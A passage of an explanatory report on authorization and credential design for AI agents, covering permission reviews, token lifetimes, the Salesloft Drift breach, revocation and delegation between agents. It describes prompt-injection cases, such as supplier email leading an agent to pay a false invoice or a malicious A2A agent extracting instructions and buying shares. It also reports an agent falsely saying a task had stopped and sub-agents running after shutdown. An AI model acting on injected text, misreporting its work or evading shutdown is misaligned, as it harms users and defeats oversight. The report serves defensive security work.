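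- Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and adds others. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new program.

The right that represents the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can detect every possible leak.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither in this proof. They also argue that a leak should mean that a right appears where it was absent at the start, rather than where it was absent just before the last step. The problem remains undecidable under their definition.

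The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it to programming languages, where no algorithm can detect every ambiguous grammar but people can still prove that a given grammar is unambiguous. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, Jones, Lipton and Snyder in the same year described a specific system for which a program can determine safety in time proportional to its size. If commands can't create anything new, an algorithm can always determine whether a system is safe, although Harrison and colleagues show that this may take impractically long.

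The office agent is even easier to analyze. None of its eight permissions lets it grant rights or create accounts, so the list is fixed, and the company only has to check whether it contains both permissions in any forbidden pair.

That would change if the contract system let anyone who can edit a contract also share it. The agent could then give an outsider access to a contract without sending any mail, and this would not appear on the company's list. Permissions to share files, invite users, create accounts or start other agents need to be listed separately in the review, because using them can change the list that the review is based on.

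New tools cause a more common version of the problem. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments. A tool's provider can also change what the tool does. Either change lets the agent do more without its developers releasing new code. A ninth permission would give the office agent eight new pairs, for a total of 36, and a review of the new tool alone would cover none of the new pairs.

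Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's definition. If an agent can find and add tools while it works, the company never has a complete list to review, and its situation begins to resemble the general case that Harrison and colleagues studied. The company can avoid this by keeping the list of tools fixed and repeating the review before each addition.

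### Two rules of thumb

Many people who connect tools to an agent won't carry out a full review. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers them a shorter test. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

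Willison argues that an attacker who can get text in front of such an agent can easily trick it into sending out private data. Vendors usually fixed the cases he collected by closing the outgoing channel. But a user who combines tools from several sources has no vendor to do this, and outgoing channels are hard to list in full because even a tool that loads an image from the web can send data out.

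Software that claims to detect injected instructions doesn't change Willison's advice, because a product that stops 95% of attacks still lets a persistent attacker through. Evidence for this comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that the researchers tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks. When they adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

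In the same post, Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. An email that persuades the office agent to pay a false invoice steals no data, so the trifecta doesn't cover it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It builds on the trifecta and on a guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which tells developers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

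- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions, or the company must have another reliable way to validate them. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

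Meta first labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without access to private data, because a stranger's text can still make it change something. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

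Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule's result then depends heavily on which systems someone classifies as sensitive. If a team classifies its ticket system as not sensitive, an agent that reads mail from strangers and edits tickets satisfies the rule, even if staff make payments based on those tickets.

The rule gives the same result as a full review for only some of the company's three forbidden pairs. An agent that can read mail and issue payments has all three properties, since the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes state. An agent that can edit tickets and issue payments has only B and C, so the rule permits this pair if the agent reads nothing from outside. An agent that can read contracts and send mail also seems to have only B and C, but suppliers often draft parts of their contracts, which would add A.

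Both tests also reject combinations that the company's rules allow. Dana's five permissions contain none of the forbidden pairs, but an agent that can read and send mail already fails both tests, because the mailbox holds private messages and strangers' text, and the agent can send private information out. Meta's example of this problem is an email assistant. Its suggested solutions include accepting mail only from trusted senders, or sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The office agent has to read mail from new suppliers, so restricting outgoing mail is more practical. The agent could write freely to addresses on file, and a person would check drafts to anyone else. A supplier on file could still trick the agent into revealing another supplier's prices.

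Meta also allows an agent to change from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The change has to be one-way, because an agent that regained that ability could send out what it had read.

Both tests can quickly rule out a dangerous design, but passing them is weaker evidence that a design is safe, as Meta acknowledges. Meta's rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a person may approve a harmful action without reading it.

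### Facts that add up

All the outcomes so far involve a permission that someone could remove. But an agent can also reveal confidential information by combining facts that the user is allowed to see. Database designers call this the inference problem. Suppose a payroll database reports only group totals. One query shows that a department of ten earns $640,000 a year, and another shows that the nine people other than its manager earn $560,000. Subtracting the second total from the first reveals the manager's salary, $80,000.

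Dana can't read contracts, but she can read invoices. If she asks the agent to compare three years of a supplier's invoices, it may find that the unit price falls from $10 to $9 on orders above 500 units. The agent would then have worked out a confidential discount in the contract using only Dana's permission to read invoices. She could do the same by hand, but it would take her days and she has no reason to try.

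Surapani and colleagues similarly warn that agents combining records, tickets, messages and code changes may reveal commercially sensitive facts that none of the sources contains. They call the database problem a structural analogy because its standard defenses don't carry over directly to agents. A database can refuse a query that is too similar to an earlier one, or add small random errors to its totals. But an agent draws on many systems and combines the results in ordinary language, so no single system receives all the queries.

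The proposals they list include labels that follow data from tool to tool, limits on the number of queries, and human approval for sensitive conclusions, though they describe these as directions rather than settled answers. But users want an agent to draw conclusions from several sources, so a control that prevents this also makes the agent much less useful. In their February 2026 draft for NIST, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has aggregated, and whether a user may see the combined answer.

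For now, the company can at least include derived facts among the outcomes it rules out. It could limit the agent to one invoice per request from a clerk to keep suppliers' discounts secret from clerks, or accept that anyone who can read all the invoices can work out the discounts.

### Who receives the answer

Even when the person who asks is allowed to see everything in an answer, others who receive it may not be, as when Omar asks about a contract in a channel that Dana also reads. South advised matching the agent's permissions to those of everyone who will receive its output. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, explains how a company could do this.

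Kolhe, who works on Okta's products for AI agents, proposes determining who will receive the answer before the agent retrieves anything. If the recipients' permissions are P₁ to Pₙ and the agent's are A, the agent may use only

A ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ.

The agent then never opens a contract that Dana isn't allowed to read, so the company doesn't depend on a filter to catch the contract's terms in the finished answer.

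Kolhe supports the proposal with four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce, and describes them as authorized retrieval with unauthorized recipients. They are weaker evidence than this description suggests, because checking the permissions of a channel's members would not have stopped them. In three of them, data could reach an attacker's server, which isn't a member of any channel. In the ServiceNow case, an attacker could impersonate a user, so the failure came before retrieval. The vulnerabilities do show that companies need to control where an agent's output goes.

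The intersection also depends on membership and permission lists being accurate when the request is made. Someone who joins the channel a week later may be able to read the old answers, and anyone can forward them.

Mail to outsiders is harder to fit into this scheme. A supplier has no permissions in the company's systems, so the intersection is empty and the agent couldn't send the supplier even a copy of its own invoice. The company therefore needs an explicit rule about what each outsider may receive, such as one that lets a supplier see only its own invoices.

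## Issuing credentials and withdrawing them

Once the company has decided which permissions the office agent gets, the agent needs a credential that the mail, invoice and payment systems will accept. Thieves may copy that credential, and the company will eventually want to withdraw it. The harm from a theft and the speed of a withdrawal depend largely on how long the credential lasts, who can use it and how precisely it describes what its holder may do.

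### Keys, tokens and lifetimes

The quickest option is usually an API key, a fixed string that a program sends with every request. Like the key of a shared service account, it works for anyone who has it, and NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo add that it gives access to everything the service offers. If an agent can read a file or log where someone has left a key, it may use the key and gain a permission that isn't on the list the company reviewed.

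An OAuth access token is better because it has a limited scope and lifetime. But it is usually a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so a thief can use it until it expires or the company revokes it.

Suppose a thief copies a token just after the server issues it, and nobody notices. A token valid for 90 days can be misused for 90 × 24 × 4 = 8,640 times as long as one valid for 15 minutes. If somebody does notice, the exposure is

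min(remaining lifetime, time until revocation takes effect).

If a company takes 12 days to revoke a stolen 90-day token, the exposure lasts 1,152 times as long as the full lifetime of a 15-minute token. Short lifetimes help most where detection is slow. Short-lived tokens still need a narrow scope, because even at one request a second, a thief can make 900 requests in 15 minutes.

The gain disappears if the thief can also renew the token. An agent that works for an hour needs four 15-minute tokens, so the server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who stole a refresh token valid for 90 days could keep collecting access tokens until it expired, so the exposure would be 90 days again. The server may require a separate secret at each renewal, but this helps only if the thief hasn't taken that secret too. The company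 should keep renewal credentials in a separate service that gives the agent only the short-lived tokens.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens to take data from hundreds of companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to assess potential customers. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held them to connect the agent to those companies' accounts at Salesforce, a service for storing customer records, and at other services.

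A client alert from the law firm MWE, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, says Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. According to The Hacker News (2025), they took both access and refresh tokens.

Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders exported large volumes of data from Salesforce between August 8 and at least August 18. The tokens gave them access to records of support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. The intruders then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The researchers think collecting credentials was the main aim.

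On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. When Google published its report on August 26, Salesloft was saying that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google added that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

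Larsen and colleagues don't say how many organizations the theft affected, but Google's team told The Hacker News that more than 700 were "potentially impacted". Later accounts often repeat the figure without "potentially". Okta, for example, writes that the breach compromised more than 700 organizations.

Each system accepted the tokens because customers had authorized Drift's access and the tokens were still valid. The systems could not distinguish Drift from someone else presenting its tokens. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, adds that each organization validated the tokens in isolation, with no shared way to flag a theft. Cloudflare, an internet security company, learned of the breach on August 23, three days after the revocation. By then Drift's tokens no longer worked, but the stolen data included 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens,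 which the revocation did not disable.

AI played little part in the theft itself. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to compromised tokens for an AI chat bot. But Google's account describes people using those tokens to query Salesforce directly, with no mention of prompt injection or a harmful action chosen by a model. Tokens stolen from an ordinary marketing program with the same access would have worked as well. AI mattered mainly because it was part of a product that hundreds of companies had connected to their customer records.

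Okta argues that the breach persisted because systems checked authorization only once, when they issued the tokens, and that the company should have revoked the tokens months earlier. Okta sells products that address both problems. Google didn't report that the tokens came from abandoned integrations, and revoking unused tokens wouldn't have protected customers who still used Drift. Rechecking Drift's permissions at each request wouldn't have helped either, unless the check required something the thief couldn't copy or detected the unusual volume of exports.

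### What the token standards add

Several standards address parts of this problem. "Proposed Standard" is the first formal level of an IETF standard, and many widely used internet standards never go beyond it.

| Standard | What it adds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | A token with a scope and a lifetime, used in place of a password | Published IETF standard |
| SPIFFE | A verifiable name for a running program | Open specification developed outside the IETF |
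| DPoP | A link between a token and one holder's key | Proposed Standard since September 2023 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A description of the exact transaction | Proposed Standard since May 2023 |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | A way for a company's login server to vouch for a user to another application | IETF working-group draft |

OAuth 2.0 lets whoever runs the authorization server decide how long a token lasts and how narrow its scope is. It also permits bearer tokens, so a company can follow the standard and still issue a broad, long-lived token that works for anyone who holds it.

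Before a server issues a token, the agent has to prove which program it is, often with a stored secret that can leak. With SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, software on the agent's machine identifies the running program and gives it a short-lived signed credential containing its name. The company still has to decide what that program may do and for whom. NIST counts SPIFFE among the foundations already available for agents. The IETF's OAuth group has been working on a standard way to use SPIFFE credentials at an OAuth server, and listed it on the agenda for its November 2025 meeting in Montreal.

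DPoP, or Demonstrating Proof of Possession, makes a stolen token harder to use. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe how it works:

1. The agent creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
2. When the agent requests a token, it signs a short statement with the private key, and the server ties the token to the public key.
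3. For each later request, the agent signs a new statement containing the time, the web address, the type of request and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The receiving system checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

A thief with only the token can't produce the signature, but one who can run code where the agent runs can also use the private key. Fett and colleagues treat that case as outside DPoP's scope. DPoP would therefore have stopped the Drift theft only if Salesloft had kept the private keys out of the intruders' reach. The signature also doesn't cover the request's content, such as a payment amount, so the encrypted connection has to protect it. If an injected instruction causes the office agent to pay a false invoice, the agent will sign that request with its own key, and the check will succeed.

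Rich Authorization Requests can limit that kind of damage by making the permission more specific. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) contrasts an ordinary scope, such as reading a profile, with permission to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A. The office agent could get a token to pay $1,200 to one supplier's account, and the payment system could refuse any other amount or account.

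Someone still has to write the description carefully, because a single entry in a request that lists "read" and "write" as actions and "contacts" and "photos" as data covers all four combinations. A company that wants the agent only to read contacts and write photos has to use two entries. Lodderstedt and colleagues also note that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, because each service defines its own fields. A server may need custom rules to check whether an agent is asking for more than it had before.

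The standard also doesn't include a way for services to publish descriptions of the fields they accept, which makes it hard for an agent to use an unfamiliar service. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, but it was still an individual draft in June 2026. Exact tokens are also hard to prepare in advance, because an agent may only discover halfway through a task which payment it needs to make. If it requests a token after reading a fraudulent email, the token may describe the fraudulent payment exactly. Something other than the model has to compare the request with the invoice before the server issues the token.

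*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes the grant that underlies Cross-App Access, the method in Okta's payroll test. A company's login server gives the agent a signed statement about the user, addressed to another application's authorization server. That server applies its own rules and issues its own access token. The company can then control connections between applications centrally, without asking the user to approve each one.

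The draft advises the second server not to issue a refresh token. Once the agent's access token and the signed statement have both expired, the agent has to go back to the company's login server, which can refuse. But in the draft's example, the login server's signed statement lasts five minutes, while the access token the agent gets for it lasts 24 hours. If the company disables Dana's account just after the agent gets that token, the agent might keep its access for a day unless someone revokes the token.

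The May 2026 version was still a working-group draft, set to expire on November 22, 2026. The more general specification it builds on was approved by the IETF's steering group in the summer and was on course to become a Proposed Standard, according to DeCock (2026) in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*. Okta says MCP has already adopted Cross-App Access under the name "Enterprise-Managed Authorization", so companies may be building on a draft that could still change.

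### Withdrawing access during a task

A company usually withdraws an employee's access when the employee leaves or changes jobs. Surapani and colleagues list many more reasons to withdraw an agent's access, including the end of a task, a new model or prompt, a leaked credential, corrupted memory and an unusual pattern of calls. They recommend recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. The company can then cut off an agent without deleting the records an auditor would need.

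Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about stored results also applies to long tasks. If Omar's agent starts paying 30 invoices at 11:50 and the company withdraws his permission to issue payments at noon, a payment system that relies on its 11:50 check will let the agent pay the rest. Tokens can cause the same problem because many contain their own scope and expiry time. A payment system can verify the issuer's signature on such a token without contacting the issuer, but it may then accept a revoked token.

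Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, argue that a permission change during a long task must interrupt the agents involved. They recommend checking authorization again at every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handoff. For the office agent, this would mean checking Omar's current permissions before each of the 30 payments. The checks would slow the agent down, and it would have to stop whenever the authorization server was unavailable, but for payments that is probably worth it.

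Alternatively, the issuer can notify other systems of events such as a revoked session or a changed credential. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard for these notices. DeCock says its main specification came out in the summer of 2025, so Kolhe went too far in writing in March 2026 that connected organizations had no standard way to receive a revocation signal. But the specification left so many choices to developers that two products could both follow it and still fail to work together. The OpenID Foundation scheduled a vote on a stricter version for September 26 to October 10, 2026. A notice is useful only if the receiving system acts on it, so a company that relies on CAEP should revoke a test account and measure how long an agent using it keeps working.

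### Work that continues after a stop

An agent's work may continue after the agent stops, because it can start other agents and give them parts of a task. Reid and colleagues describe how these sub-agents can keep running, with nobody overseeing them, after someone terminates the supervising agent. They recommend that a supervisor pass any shutdown order on to its sub-agents. A supervisor that crashes may never send that order, so they also recommend a time limit on every agent and a cap on how many can run at once.

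The command that stops a task can be unreliable. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested this in two coding agents, five runs each. Anthropic's Claude Code reported that it had stopped the task and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. OpenAI's Codex CLI did stop the task. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined six widely used agent frameworks and found that in all of them, work could still take effect after someone cancelled it or it timed out.

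In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain why the usual steps for stopping an agent aren't enough. In their example, an agent reserves something with an outside provider and places a message in a queue. The person in charge then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process end. But the queue has already accepted the message, so another program can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

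| Step | What it establishes | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | The system accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work already under way, including work by sub-agents |
| End the agent's process | That process has ended | Queued messages, scheduled jobs and tasks on other machines |
| Revoke the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Other tokens obtained with it, stored permission checks and work already accepted |

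Their solution attaches a version number to each grant of authority. To withdraw the grant, the company raises the number and tells every system that can carry out an action to refuse requests with the old one. It then accounts for messages still in transit between systems. The company treats the withdrawal as complete only when every system has confirmed its part. If evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", however long the company has waited. Work that also has valid authority from somebody else can continue under that authority, so stopping Omar's task needn't stop a sub-agent that is also working for another manager.

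In Zhu and Wang's tests, an already scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone or after raising the version number alone. When the receiving system also refused the old number, the action failed, even after a restart. The tests used no outside providers, so they support the design but don't show that real mail or payment services can follow it. If a service can't refuse old requests or report what it has accepted, the result will always be uncertain.

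Withdrawing a credential cannot undo everything an agent has done with it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking access to a data source can block future reads, but data the workflow has already stored needs separate controls, and nobody can get back data that has reached a recipient. Suppose the office agent reads a contract at 11:55 and loses access to contracts at noon. When it writes to a supplier at 12:05, the contract's text may still be in the model's input. To keep the terms inside the company, someone would also have to suspend the agent's permission to send mail, or end the session and delete what the agent had stored.

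## Passing authority from one agent to another

Large tasks often involve more than one agent. Suppose Omar asks the office agent to go through suppliers' complaints in his mailbox, check each one against the invoices, and note the result on the ticket whose number the supplier quotes. Years of invoices would leave no room for anything else in the model's input, so the office agent might coordinate the work and start a second agent, the helper, to compare the figures. Omar has then delegated the task to the coordinating agent, which has delegated part of it to the helper.

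In many systems, nobody decides how much authority the helper gets. The helper may call the invoice system with a credential that identifies only the coordinating agent, so the invoice system has no information about Omar or his request. The helper may have its own account, with wider permissions than the task needs. Or the coordinating agent may pass on a token that is valid but doesn't include the limits Omar had in mind. Surapani and colleagues call the result authority drift. By the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it is broader, lasts longer or is harder to attribute than the one the user gave.

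### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a user asks only for a summary of some invoices.

| Step | What happens | The read-only limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user authorizes a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox | In force |
| 2 | The agent reads a message that contains an outsider's text | In force |
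| 3 | The text asks for something else, such as a payment | In force |
| 4 | The agent passes this request to a finance agent without the limit | Lost |
| 5 | A tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request | Missing |
| 6 | The service at the end confirms who is calling and accepts | Missing |

The prompt injection succeeds at step 3, but it does no harm until step 4. If the coordinating agent had tried to make the payment itself with a read-only credential, the payment service would have rejected the request. But the finance agent can make payments, and it received the request without the user's condition. At step 6, the service can identify the caller but can't detect the problem, because it has no record of what the user originally allowed.

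Some commercial products permit this. Surapani and colleagues examined the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents in Amazon's cloud. When one agent calls another there, it uses the permissions attached to its role rather than a narrower version of what the user delegated. Amazon's system checks whether the role may make each call, but the role is the same whatever the user asked for.

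### Narrowing authority at each handoff

The standard remedy is attenuation, which means narrowing authority each time someone delegates it, so that the receiver never holds more than the giver. Let P₀ be Omar's eight permissions, T₁ the permissions that the coordinating agent needs for the task, and T₂ those that the helper needs for its part. Each agent then gets only what its predecessor has and its own work requires:

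P₁ = P₀ ∩ T₁ = {read mail, read invoices, edit tickets}

P₂ = P₁ ∩ T₂ = {read invoices}

An intersection can remove permissions but never add them, so P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀, and the pattern continues however long the chain becomes. This holds even if the coordinating agent is misled. Suppose a supplier's email leads it to request a helper that can read invoices and issue payments. The helper still gets only "read invoices", because the coordinating agent doesn't have permission to issue payments.

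The benefit is clearest when the helper fails, whether through its own mistake, an injected instruction or an attacker who takes it over.

| What a failed helper has | All of Omar's permissions passed on | Authority narrowed at each handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 8 | 1 |
| Pairs of permissions | 28 | 0 |
| Pairs the company forbids | 3 | 0 |
| Ability to send mail, change records or pay | Yes | No |
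| Ability to give the coordinating agent a false answer | Yes | Yes |

The coordinating agent's three permissions form three pairs, and the company forbids none of them.

The calculation holds only if the helper has no other way into the company's systems. If it also has its own account that can issue payments, the payment system will accept that account, and the narrower credential gives no protection. The suppliers' emails can't widen T₁ if software sets it from Omar's request before any agent reads them.

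Permission to "read invoices" is still broad if the helper needs only six invoices from one supplier. Limits on object, amount, time or number of uses can narrow authority further, but someone has to translate the task into limits that a program can check. In another of Surapani and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo on a $1,500 budget, and a booking agent finds a ticket for $847. They found no standard way to turn "book the cheapest flight" into "charge exactly $847" in a form that the payment service could enforce.

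### Recording the chain

OAuth Token Exchange, the standard that lets a server issue one token naming both Dana and her agent, also covers longer chains of delegation. In a token for Omar's task, the "act" field would name the helper, and a second "act" field inside it could name the coordinating agent as the earlier actor.

A related field, "may_act", identifies a party allowed to act for the token's subject. If Omar's token lists the coordinating agent there, the server can use that to approve an exchange requested by the coordinating agent and reject one requested by an unknown program.

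Both fields identify parties, but the new token's scope determines what those parties may do. The server can issue a token that correctly lists Omar, the coordinating agent and the helper and still covers all eight permissions. That record would help an auditor after a false payment, but nothing in the token would cause the payment system to refuse the payment. As with a single agent, the company has to configure the server to narrow the scope.

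The standard treats earlier actors in the chain as informational only, as *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The payment system should base its decision on the subject and the current actor, so it isn't supposed to refuse a payment because an agent that reads outsiders' mail appears earlier in the chain. The agents also don't sign their own handoffs, so the receiving system has to trust that the server that signed the token recorded the chain correctly.

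Prasad and colleagues propose six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose. Their June 2026 version was an individual draft due to expire on December 17. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses a more basic problem, the lack of a consistent way to describe a delegated actor across different kinds of token. That April draft was due to expire on November 1.

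### Fixing the details at the start

Transaction Tokens take a different approach. They fix the purpose and details of a request when it enters a company's systems, and every later service receives the same signed statement. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe the sequence:

1. A request arrives at the edge of the company's network with an ordinary access token.
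2. The system that receives it sends that token, and details of the request, to a special token service.
3. The service returns a short-lived signed token containing the user, the purpose and any details that must not change.
4. Each internal service uses this token to authorize its call to the next one.

In one example, a Transaction Token authorizes a customer's purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and lasts six minutes. A service further down the chain can't change the order to 1,000 shares, because that would invalidate the signature. If Omar approved a payment of $1,200 on one invoice, a token could similarly carry that amount through every program involved.

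In the invoice example, the payment service would have had grounds to refuse at step 6 if the token's purpose had been "summarize invoices". But because every service gets the same token, the authority doesn't narrow at each step. If Omar's token covered everything the coordinating agent needs, the helper could use it to edit tickets as well as read invoices.

With Transaction Tokens, as with Rich Authorization Requests, an agent may discover the details only halfway through its task. If it finds five wrong invoices, it needs new tokens to act on them, and someone has to decide whether those actions are still part of Omar's task. The tokens work only inside one trust domain, meaning a group of systems under the same security controls, so an outside company's agent can't use them.

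According to the status page for the draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, the working group has agreed on the text and planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the draft by using the "act" field to add the agent's identity. It was a separate individual draft, and its May version was due to expire on November 23.

### Credentials that the holder can narrow

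With an ordinary OAuth token, the coordinating agent must ask the authorization server for a narrower token to give its helper. Macaroons, a design from 2014, let the holder make the narrower token without contacting anyone. Each macaroon carries a list of conditions, called caveats, and any holder can add caveats but can't remove them.

The protection comes from a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can work back from the code to the key. The invoice system starts with a secret key k:

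s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "read only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "supplier 118 only")

Each code is the key used to calculate the next. The coordinating agent holds a macaroon with the first caveat and the code s₁. It adds the second caveat, calculates s₂, and gives the helper the identifier, both caveats and s₂. When the helper asks for an invoice, the invoice system repeats the calculation from k and compares the result with s₂. To delete "supplier 118 only", the helper would need s₁, which it never received and can't calculate from s₂.

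Biscuit is a newer design that works on the same principle. It uses public keys, so a service can check a token without holding the secret that created it.

Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for agent authorization. They rated only capabilities, the family that includes macaroons, as complete within their own scope for narrowing authority at each step. They note that the evidence for using capabilities throughout a system of agents is still conceptual, although macaroons are already in operational use elsewhere.

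Macaroons let an agent narrow the authority it passes on but don't require it to, so a carelessly built coordinating agent can hand over its own macaroon unchanged. The receiving system also has to be able to interpret each caveat. The invoice system can interpret "Supplier 118 only", but the mail system may not be able to, and agents from different makers have no shared vocabulary for such limits. Because the issuer isn't involved in the handoff, it may have no record of the helper until the helper makes a request.

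Okta, itself an identity provider, says that no major identity provider supports macaroons or Biscuit natively. A company that already uses OAuth can get much of the same effect by requesting a narrower token at every handoff, though each handoff then requires an extra call to the server.

| Approach | What limits the next agent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange | The scope that the server puts in the new token | Published IETF standard since 2020 |
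| Transaction Tokens | A purpose and details fixed at the start and shared by every service | IETF working-group draft |
| Macaroons | Caveats that any holder can add | Published design in operational use, outside the main identity products |
| Biscuit | Caveats that any holder can add | Open specification, outside the main identity products |

### What agent software provides by default

These mechanisms help only if the software that runs the agents uses them. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) examined four widely used examples of such software under the strict assumption that an attacker fully controls the output of every agent's model. Even then, a safe system would keep each agent within its delegated authority. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents.

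Three of the four, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, are frameworks that developers use to build agents. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None had a built-in way to confine a delegated agent, so calls outside an agent's task went through unless the developer had added a check. The frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems, so this is a gap for developers to fill rather than a defect. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit in which Mellafe Zuvic likewise found that LangGraph doesn't recheck each call by default.

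The fourth was MCP's authorization specification, which did somewhat better. It ties each token to one server, so a thief can't use it at another, and it supports short-lived tokens. But it has no way to narrow authority as it passes from one agent to the next, or to record the chain of agents. Its protections also work only if people use them. Dantuluri and Sundi cite Zhou and colleagues' survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that more than 40% exposed tools without authentication.

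None of the nine identity and delegation standards that Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed met all eight of their requirements. Macaroons and Biscuit narrow authority, while SPIFFE and DPoP tie a credential to its holder, but Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile that combines narrowing, a link to the receiving agent, a short lifetime and a check outside the model at every handoff.

They therefore built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At each handoff, it issues a new token that grants narrower permissions than the last, works only for the receiving agent and soon expires. The broker also checks every tool call. It blocked all four attacks they had defined, withstood 11 attempts to defeat its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with a model's response time.

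In 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could reach all 8,100 possible actions in the company's systems when agents passed on one broad credential. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average.

The size of that difference is weak evidence about real companies because Dantuluri and Sundi, as they acknowledge, chose both the number of actions and the size of the tasks. Their more useful result is that the actions a helper can take under the broker depend only on its task. If the company connects another thousand actions, a helper with a broad credential can use all of them, but a helper with a narrowed credential gets no new access.

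A known weakness of the broker is that an attacker who can present another agent's identity can use that agent's stolen token. The tests did not include a live model, and nobody has yet built the broker into the four systems. Real tools will be harder to describe than the test's simple pairs of tool and resource. A broker like this also cannot refuse a harmful action that is within an agent's authority. For example, if the coordinating agent is allowed to edit tickets and a supplier's email leads it to make a false edit, the token is valid and the broker allows the edit.

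### Instructions that travel back up the chain

Narrowing a helper agent's authority does not prevent its answers from misleading the agent that asked for them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 using Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different makers find each other and share work.

In tests, a user's financial assistant asked a malicious outside research assistant for market news. Before returning the news, the research assistant used the open session to send the financial assistant further messages. In one test, a series of apparently harmless questions led the financial assistant to disclose its instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the user. In another, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably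 have seen only the news summary.

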